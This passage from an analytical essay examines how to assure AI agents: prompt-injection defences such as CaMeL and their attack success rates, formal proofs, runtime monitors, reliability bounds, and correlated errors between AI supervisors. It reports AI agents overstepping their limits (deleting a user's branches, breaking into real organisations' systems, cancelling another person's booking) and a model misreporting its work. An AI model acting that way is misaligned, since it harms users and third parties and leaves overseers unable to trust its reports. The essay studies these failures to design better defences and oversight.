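Others have measured larger performance losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran teams of agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. One difficulty is that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. Stronger models are probably better at planning without seeing the output,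 so the loss may continue to shrink.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much larger loss. In its tests, an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw's own design completed 59. Because CaMeL had to be adapted to another team's test software, the result is better evidence about that set-up than about CaMeL in general. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than simple filters in its tests.

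Enforcing policies can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies switched off, so their figures reflect only the fixed plan. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models they tested, but CaMeL blocked every attack when the checks were on. A bank using CaMeL therefore could not get both the higher completion rate and the security.

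### When benchmark scores can't tell two agents apart

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had it. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
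| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For GPT-5.5, disposition and architecture got the same perfect score, with the same upper bound of 0.4%, but the scores don't show everything that architecture can add. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted these particular attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it may not resist stronger ones. They point to large-scale tests in which people adapted their attacks to the model and had some success against every leading model. For a single agent, CaMeL adds a reason to expect that an untried attack would fail to change the plan, because the planning model never receives the attacker's text. For a team, that reason holds only with the researchers' change to how the agents communicate. With that change, none of the attacks on any of the five models succeeded.

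The software must also do what its designers intended. Engineers can review the interpreter's code and test it in the usual ways, which they can't do with a disposition. Even then, the guarantee covers only the property the design enforces. The banking results show how much an attacker can still do within an unaltered plan.

### Is CaMeL a design property or a supervisor?

CaMeL's guarantee comes from an interpreter that monitors every tool call and can refuse it. The planning model may be as easy to deceive as any other, but its position in the system protects it. The interpreter is a supervisory layer if "the agent" means only the language model, but part of the agent's design if it means the whole system. Lu and Bengio make the same point about assurance in general, where the system under assessment may be a single model or an agent that includes its own guardrails, and an agent together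 with its external controls can become a component of a larger system.

In one respect, CaMeL belongs with design. A company can add a supervisor to a finished agent without changing it, but developers have to build the agent around CaMeL because it determines which model reads what. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* explains the benefit of dividing an agent this way. When planning, choosing tools and executing commands are separate components with strict interfaces, if the planner makes a mistake, the next component can refuse a call that is badly formed or outside the agent's authority.

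Assurance depends more on what kind of mechanism enforces a rule than on whether that mechanism is inside or outside the agent. CaMeL's interpreter and an external cap on payments are both conventional code that engineers can analyse. A model's trained caution and an AI supervisor's verdicts both come from language models, so the evidence for them has to come largely from tests.

### Proofs that a computer can check

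Two papers from 2026 replace informal arguments about such architectures with proofs. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label showing whether it is secret or untrusted. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Roughly, noninterference means that changing the secrets would not change what an outsider can observe. Because language models respond partly at random, the theorem is about the probabilities of different observations. It does not cover what an outsider could learn from whether a run finishes. The proof-checking program Lean verified the theorem. The proof applies directly to the interpreter that calls the language model, which avoids the usual risk that engineers build something different from what they verified.

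An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks don't contradict the theorem, because in both cases the agent's plan had declared that it trusted a piece of outside data. The language allows such declarations because some useful tasks require them. The guarantee also depends on a developer labelling every source correctly and placing checks on every sensitive tool.

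A system that tracks only where data came from cannot distinguish some attacks from legitimate work. If a user tells an agent to pay a bill using the instructions in an attached file, and someone has replaced the file, the agent is doing what the user asked when it follows the false instructions. Garby and colleagues observe that four independently built systems all have trouble with cases like this. Stopping the payment requires either a judgement that the file looks suspicious or a rule that rejects all instructions from files, including genuine ones.

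Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, objects that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, is supposed to reveal when its user is free. He proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if any two secrets that an attacker can tell apart by interacting with it could also be told apart by interacting with the reference agent. Injections then reveal nothing that the task would not reveal anyway. The assistant passes this test if a hidden instruction makes it send the user's calendar, because an ordinary request would have got the same reply, but fails if the instruction makes it send a password-reset code.

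Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule that withdraws tools from an agent. If a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use, and does so at the moment the agent first reads untrusted content, then every plan is relatively secure. This holds however readily the model follows injections, provided that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the timing of the model's response to it doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. Some of the 25 small agents he analyses withdraw the tools only after the first untrusted read, and these can leak in the interval.

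The fence that the theorem relies on can stop an agent from completing its task, and the definition doesn't account for this. For example, an agent that must reply to an email after reading it can't do so if the fence has removed its ability to send. The reference agent has the same fence and fails in the same way, so comparing the two shows no difference. Dongol says that someone must check separately whether the agent can complete its task. He also excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan from which to construct a reference agent. Many general-purpose agents work this way, so this result is consistent with the judgement of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

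None of these guarantees would have stopped the agent in Anthropic's example from deleting the branches, because it misjudged what its own user wanted rather than following a hidden instruction. In CaMeL, the planning model could have made the same mistake and written the deletion into the program. Dongol also leaves the planner's correctness out of scope. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendencies to exceed its authority and misreport its work are also failures of the trusted model, so an architecture that protects the model from outsiders doesn't prevent them unless a policy happens to forbid the resulting action.

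### Proof against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to cover the agent's own mistakes as well, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may be absolute or may put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

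The branch deletion is a favourable case because Git is software with documented behaviour, so engineers could write an accurate model of the relevant commands. This world model would describe what each command does to the branches on the user's computer and on the server. The specification could say that no branch disappears from the server unless the user named it. A verifier could then reject the agent's proposed program unless it can prove that the program can't delete any other branch.

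An agent that negotiates with suppliers is a much harder case. Its effects depend on how people interpret its messages and what they do next, and nobody has a mathematical model that reliably predicts this. The specification is also difficult to write, because "the agent does not damage the company's reputation" has no agreed mathematical definition. These problems are the main objection to the approach as a general solution, because for open-ended tasks the proof would apply to a simplified model of the world that might leave out the worst outcomes.

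Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to ε when the world model is adequate, and there is a probability δ that the model is inadequate in some way that matters. The total probability of harm is then at most ε + δ, because harm must occur either when the model is adequate or when it isn't. A proof might bring ε down to one in a million, but if there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall bound is still about 1%. Better evidence for the model would lower that bound much more than further work on the proof.

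Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and where the system will operate. A model can also be cautious, allowing for everything that might happen without predicting what will. For example, engineers can show that a robot never enters a room by assuming that people could be anywhere, without predicting where they will walk. This is a good answer for tasks with a limited range of effects. It is less convincing for the negotiating agent, because a model that allows for every possible human reaction would include disastrous ones, and the verifier would have to reject almost every message.

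Lu and Bengio favour a learned alternative called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor, a model that estimates the likely consequences of an action but has no goals. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the chance that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts a service or creates a new weakness. Other software would compare these estimates with fixed thresholds. Developers would train the predictor only for accuracy and would not reward it for the effects of its predictions, so that it has no incentive to mislead. This could cover far more situations than a hand-written world model. But the estimates would not prove that an action is safe, and the evidence that the predictor is accurate and disinterested would again come partly from tests of a trained model.

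### Harm that depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether a model can be safe by itself. They argue that whether an output causes harm often depends on context the model lacks. Their main example is phishing, in which fraudsters send messages that appear to come from a trusted sender. The text of such an email may be ordinary, with the harmful part in an attachment or on a linked page. A model that writes the text has no information about what the sender will attach.

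Training can't remove this limit. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model, in identical words, for a polite email telling a customer to open the attached invoice, and 10 of them are fraudsters. A model that always helps will help all 10, while one that always refuses will turn away 990 honest people. If it refuses at random half the time, it will help about 5 fraudsters and turn away about 495 honest people. Nothing in the request distinguishes the two groups, so even a model with perfect judgement would have to choose among these outcomes.

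Agents have had the same problem. Lu and Bengio describe security exercises in which Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, which they took to be part of the exercise, using commands that would have been harmless in the simulation.

But these cases also show that the argument is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can look for the missing context or ask about it. In one of the exercises, a newer model and an older one both concluded that their target was probably real. The newer model stopped and the older one carried on, so they differed in disposition. Lu and Bengio discuss a personal agent whose user asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. It cancelled the booking of the person at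 the front. The agent already knew that the booking belonged to someone else, and a more considerate one would have left it alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no disposition can guarantee harmless results in every setting, and testing a model apart from its setting can't establish such a guarantee. Dispositions still matter, because caution, honesty about completed work and a readiness to ask questions are useful in almost any setting. Developers can test for them, though such tests have limits.

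Their argument does not weaken CaMeL's guarantee, because the interpreter checks only where the data came from and whether the policy allows it to go to a particular recipient, not whether the action is harmful. Whoever writes the policy needs the context instead, and must know which people may see the meeting notes. A proof against a world model also depends on context, which must be put into the model and the specification before the agent starts work.

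Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should be placed where the relevant information is. An email provider, for example, can scan an attachment that the language model never saw. This supports controls outside the model, but not every kind of supervisor. A supervisor that reads only the conversation the agent has already read faces the same choice among the 1,000 identical requests. It can do better only if it has information the agent lacks, such as the company's list of approved suppliers or a record of what the company's other agents have paid.

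## When do engineers rely on a monitor instead of the machine it watches?

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often have to use machines too complex to verify. In some cases they base the safety argument on a simpler device that monitors the machine. The University of York's work on guardrails gives the example of a drone flown by an AI system. A winged aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift, when the air meets its wings at too steep an angle. Instruments can measure how close the drone is to a stall, and conventional software can prevent the AI from flying any closer to one. For this hazard, a regulator can base certification on the evidence for that software without establishing how well the AI flies.

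### How a simple controller protects a complex one

Engineers call this method runtime assurance. A simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller before the system crosses a limit. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to apply it to aircraft that contain complex functions. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper that Crenshaw (2008) summarises. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists its three components:

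- A high-performance controller does the normal work. It can be as complex as its designers like, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- A high-assurance controller serves as the fallback. It may perform worse, but engineers can show that it keeps the system safe.
- A decision module watches the state of the system and the commands that the first controller proposes, and switches to the fallback if a command is unsafe.

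In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't verify a faster one. They can let the fast program rearrange the list while a verified component stops it from adding, removing or changing items. The component then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

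Some outputs, such as a sorted list, are easy to check, but there may be no way to check that a steering command is the right one. The Simplex monitor only checks whether the fallback could still recover after the command. If it could, the monitor lets the command through, even if it was a poor choice. The monitor's designers therefore need to know much less about flying.

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older, simpler controller can handle. The component that nobody can verify may also be a person. Some patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button, and the pump has to be safe however often they press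 it.

### Leaving enough time to recover

A monitor must intervene before the drone stalls. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit, from recoverable ones, from which the fallback can keep the system within those limits from then on. A drone just above its stalling speed and slowing quickly is in an admissible state, but the fallback may be unable to prevent a stall.

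Suppose a drone stalls in level flight at 12 metres per second. The fallback lowers the nose and adds power, but the drone may lose another 2 metres per second before it starts to speed up, so the lowest recoverable speed is 14. The drone can also slow down between the monitor's checks. If it can lose at most 5 metres per second every second and the monitor checks ten times a second, the speed can fall by 0.5 between checks, so the monitor must switch to the fallback at 14.5. A monitor that checked only once a second would have to switch at 19, which can be just as safe but takes control from the AI much more often.

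The calculation depends on knowing which states are recoverable. A real drone stalls at a higher speed when it turns or carries a heavy load, so a threshold calculated for level flight could be too low. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule is limited mainly by how well engineers can describe the set of recoverable states.

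The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by falling back on a predefined roll and pull. The survey also reports that two schools disagree about how much engineers must verify. One requires them to verify the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, while the other makes no assumptions about the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) supports the second view with a proof that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback, though engineers still have to verify the checks themselves. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

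Some machines can't reach a safe state quickly. The University of York uses the term "minimum risk state" for the condition a system should enter when it can't continue normally. A car can slow down and pull over, but a ship may have to sail for several days to reach port, or stay where it is until a rescue crew arrives. Its fallback must therefore be able to do a lot of sailing.

The fallback and the monitor must also keep working when other parts of the system fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the controller, fallback and monitor share an operating system, a crash in that system disables the protection too. Sha's remedy is to implement the simple subsystem directly in a separate programmable chip, where such faults can't affect it.

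### What testing can't establish

Engineers could instead test the complex controller until its record is good enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined this option for the most demanding uses of software. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

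Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. That is roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft.

Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the software less than four times as reliable, because testers find and remove the faults that show up often early on, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

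A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. Engineers therefore need another long period without failures before they can have high confidence in the repaired program. A new model inside an agent needs fresh tests for the same reason.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Computers had become fast and cheap enough for very long simulated tests. The main doubts were now about matters such as whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the software used to identify failures was correct. They also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can claim. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

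### A bound for two channels

Some safety requirements are nonetheless far stricter than testing can support, and one way to meet them is to combine two kinds of evidence. This idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needed to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

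Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what such a claim is worth. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Either can make the system safe, so the system fails only if both fail on the same demand. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one possible demand on which it would fail. The derivation has three steps:

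1. A perfect B never fails. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B.
3. B either has a flaw or doesn't, and this is equally true on every demand. Knowing that it has one gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the first factor is simply p_A.

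The result is P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The bound is cautious because it treats an imperfect B as if it failed every time A did.

Multiplying the failure rates of two channels usually gives the wrong rate for both failing together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two complex channels fails on 10% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the rates gives one in a million. But even if the channels fail independently on hard demands, both fail on 1% of them. The true rate is therefore one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the product. To correct the calculation, an assessor would need to know how much the same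 demands are difficult for both channels (the covariance of their "difficulty functions"), which is rarely known. Reasoning about whether a channel is perfect avoids this problem, because perfection doesn't depend on which demand comes next.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities: a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is flawed and the system might fail as often as A does. Over 100,000 demands, the expected number of failures is at most one, but the worst case is a 1% chance of about 100 failures. An operator who sees even one failure should stop trusting the bound.

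Littlewood and Rushby also allow for causes that could make both channels fail, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to do. If C is the probability of such a cause, the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which roughly doubles the bound in the example to 2 in 100,000. Better channels would then make little difference. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000.

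C also accounts for dependence between an assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B. Nobody knows either probability exactly, and an assessor who sees A fail in testing may start to wonder whether the same developers understood the requirements for B. The three-step derivation does not remove this dependence, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to it in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. One way round it is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for p_B, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

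### False activations and the wrong rule

The bound covers only failures to act, but adding a monitor also creates the risk that it will act when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to aircraft subsystems in which a simple monitor watches a complex operational channel. If false activations are very harmful, they suggest that the chance that the monitor is imperfect in this respect may need to be as low as one in a million. If an alarm only sends the pilots to a checklist, a much higher chance is acceptable.

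A monitor can work exactly as specified and still cause harm if its rule is wrong. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, as its specification required, and the pilots' main instruments went blank for a while during the recovery.

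In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, though there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was producing the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. Both the fuel system and the warning failed because the design was wrong about when a control computer counted as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, a property that comes directly from the safety case. Such a monitor would have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms.

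### Two rankings that seem to conflict

Even if a monitor can support this much of the safety argument, many safety engineers would still prefer a safer machine. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, argued for "inherently safer design", which removes a hazard instead of controlling it. A factory that doesn't store a poisonous chemical can't leak it. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and other protective measures, then information for users. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act does much the same for high-risk AI systems. Providers should first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then add control measures for the remaining risks, and also give users information and, where appropriate, training.

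The University of York's white paper offers a tentative ranking for AI that looks like the reverse, with a conventional control outside the AI first and changes to the AI model fourth.

The branch deletion shows where the rankings differ. On a plain reading, they would classify three possible protections like this:

| Protection | Kletz, ISO 12100 and Article 9(5) | York |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent no permission to delete shared branches | First, because it removes the hazard | First, as a conventional external control |
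| Use a fixed rule that blocks any deletion the user didn't name | Second, as a protective measure | First, as a conventional external control |
| Train the model to ask before it deletes | First, if "design" includes training | Fourth, as a change to the model |

The sharpest conflict is over training, but Kletz's reason for putting design first mostly resolves it. His reason is that an absent hazard can't cause harm, whatever else goes wrong. Training doesn't remove the hazard, because a more cautious agent is less likely to delete the branches but still can. Withholding the permission to delete them is the equivalent of Kletz's not storing the chemical, and it is also at the top of York's ranking.

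The rankings differ even less when "design" means the design of the whole system. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) study architectures that combine untrusted elements with trusted ones so that the whole can be considered safe. The drone's stall monitor is external to the AI but part of the drone, so including it is a decision about the drone's design. Article 9(5) likewise refers to the design of the AI system, which includes more than the model. A provider that complied only by retraining the model would be relying on the kind of measure that York ranks low.

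Kletz and York still disagree about whether removing a hazard should come before guarding against it. Here Kletz's order, which puts removal first, is better. A monitor can switch too late or have its threshold in the wrong place, and withholding a permission from the agent avoids both failures. But an agent whose job is to delete old branches needs permission to delete, so the choice is between a fixed rule and a well-trained model. York's order is then right wherever a fixed rule can describe the harm, because the evidence for the rule is much stronger, but it helps little where no such rule exists.

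### A capped payment and a coding job

The cases in which engineers trust the monitor share several conditions. This section applies them to two jobs for an AI agent. In the first, the agent pays suppliers, and a monitor blocks any payment that would bring the total paid on an invoice above the amount due. In the second, a company asks the agent to make its online shop faster without specifying how.

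| Condition | Capped payment | Coding job |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can measure the danger before harm occurs | Yes, from the amount and the running total | For a few actions, such as deleting a database, but not for a subtle flaw in new code |
| The rule matches the harm closely | For overpayment, yes. It doesn't cover payment to the wrong supplier | No. Nobody can list in advance every change that would damage the shop |
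| The monitor is simple enough to verify | Yes, it needs only some arithmetic and a record of payments | Fixed rules are, but anything able to judge the code is not |
| There is a safe fallback and time to use it | Yes, the company keeps its money while a person looks into it | Usually, until the new code goes live |
| The monitor controls every relevant action and the agent can't alter it | Yes, if the bank accepts payments only through the monitor | Harder, because the agent writes and runs programs |
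| False activations are cheap | Usually, at the price of a late payment | Not always, since stopping halfway through a change to a database may leave it unusable |

The payment meets the conditions about as well as the drone does, and better in one respect, because it needs no margin. A payment can wait while the monitor decides, whereas a drone keeps moving. If the agent tries to overpay 1 invoice in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor has a flaw, the bound on overpayment is 1 in 100,000 invoices, plus an allowance for common causes, such as a wrong amount in the invoice record that both the agent and the monitor use.

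Deliberate attacks weaken the calculation. p_A assumes that invoices arrive as they do in ordinary business, but someone using prompt injection chooses what the agent reads and might make it fail nearly every time. If attackers learn of a flaw in the monitor, they will also attack more often, so the third step of the derivation no longer holds. The simpler bound still holds, so the system fails with a probability of at most p_B, or 1 in 100, again before accounting for common causes. A company worried about fraud must therefore get nearly all its assurance from the monitor, which is a strong reason to keep the monitor simple.

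The coding job does not meet the first two conditions. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents and observes that goals such as "use tools safely" are partial, depend on context and extend over time. A stall has the same physical definition on every flight, but whether a change to the shop's code is safe depends on what the rest of the code does, what customers do and what the company wants.

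The fallback is less certain too. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but this won't recover customer orders lost in the meantime. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot whose software modules received repeated upgrades. When a new version misbehaved after activation, returning to the old one succeeded in 79.8% of cases. This result may not carry over to an online shop, but a fallback that fails about one time in five would need its own safety argument.

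A company can still put fixed rules around the riskiest parts of the coding job, such as access to customer data, and each of these rules may meet the conditions. For the rest, it would probably use a second AI model to review the agent's work. Littlewood and Rushby note that a single failure in testing destroys a claim of perfection, and AI supervisors have published error rates. For such a reviewer, p_B is therefore 1, and the two-channel bound on system failure is p_A, the same as for the agent alone. The reviewer may still catch most of the agent's mistakes, but to support that claim, the company would have to measure how often both models get the same action wrong.

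## Can one AI system be an independent check on another?

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of the same program, and the system acts on the output that most versions agree on. Such a system should be very reliable if separately written programs fail independently.

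*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million.

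Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, more than one would have failed in about 126 cases. That happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed together.

The common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain the result. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

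The experiment covered a single small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the work. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded that several versions may still be better than one, but that nobody should calculate their combined reliability as if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software as reliable as life-critical systems require.

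### How much a second supervisor adds

Suppose two AI supervisors check the same agent, and each misses 10% of its harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If they always miss the same actions, both miss 10%, and the second supervisor adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the false-negative rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

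| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both miss | Share of the first supervisor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If either supervisor can block an action, making the second more independent leads to more false alarms. When each blocks 1% of harmless actions, together they block almost 2% if their false alarms are independent, but only 1% if they block the same ones.

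The same reasoning applies to an agent and its supervisor. When an agent attempts a harmful action by mistake, its own judgement has failed, and a supervisor with similar judgement will tend to approve the action. This is a common-mode failure, in which two components fail on the same occasion for the same reason. The supervisor's false-negative rate could be much higher on these actions than on harmful actions that researchers invented for a test.

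### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models, where random choice would give 33%. On the leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

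After allowing for other differences, models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues then had some models mark others' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A supervisor that is weaker than its agent might likewise block good actions it doesn't understand.

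Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this calculation into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how much probability each model gives to each answer.

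Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The more similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of this correlation, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

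Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models taking multiple-choice tests, more capable models made more similar mistakes. They could not establish the cause of this correlation. If it holds for supervision, replacing both an agent and its supervisor with more capable models would mean that each made fewer errors, but their remaining errors would be more likely to coincide.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. They asked three companies' models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone. If two supervisors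 each missed 10% of harmful actions and their misses were this closely correlated, about 6% of harmful actions would get past both.

Buying a model from another company doesn't solve the problem. In the same tests, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between three Gemini models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared errors than which company made each model. They measured how similarly two models write by compressing their text together, which produces a smaller file when the texts share patterns. On ten benchmarks, the pairs that wrote most differently had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that wrote most alike, but they still agreed more often than chance.

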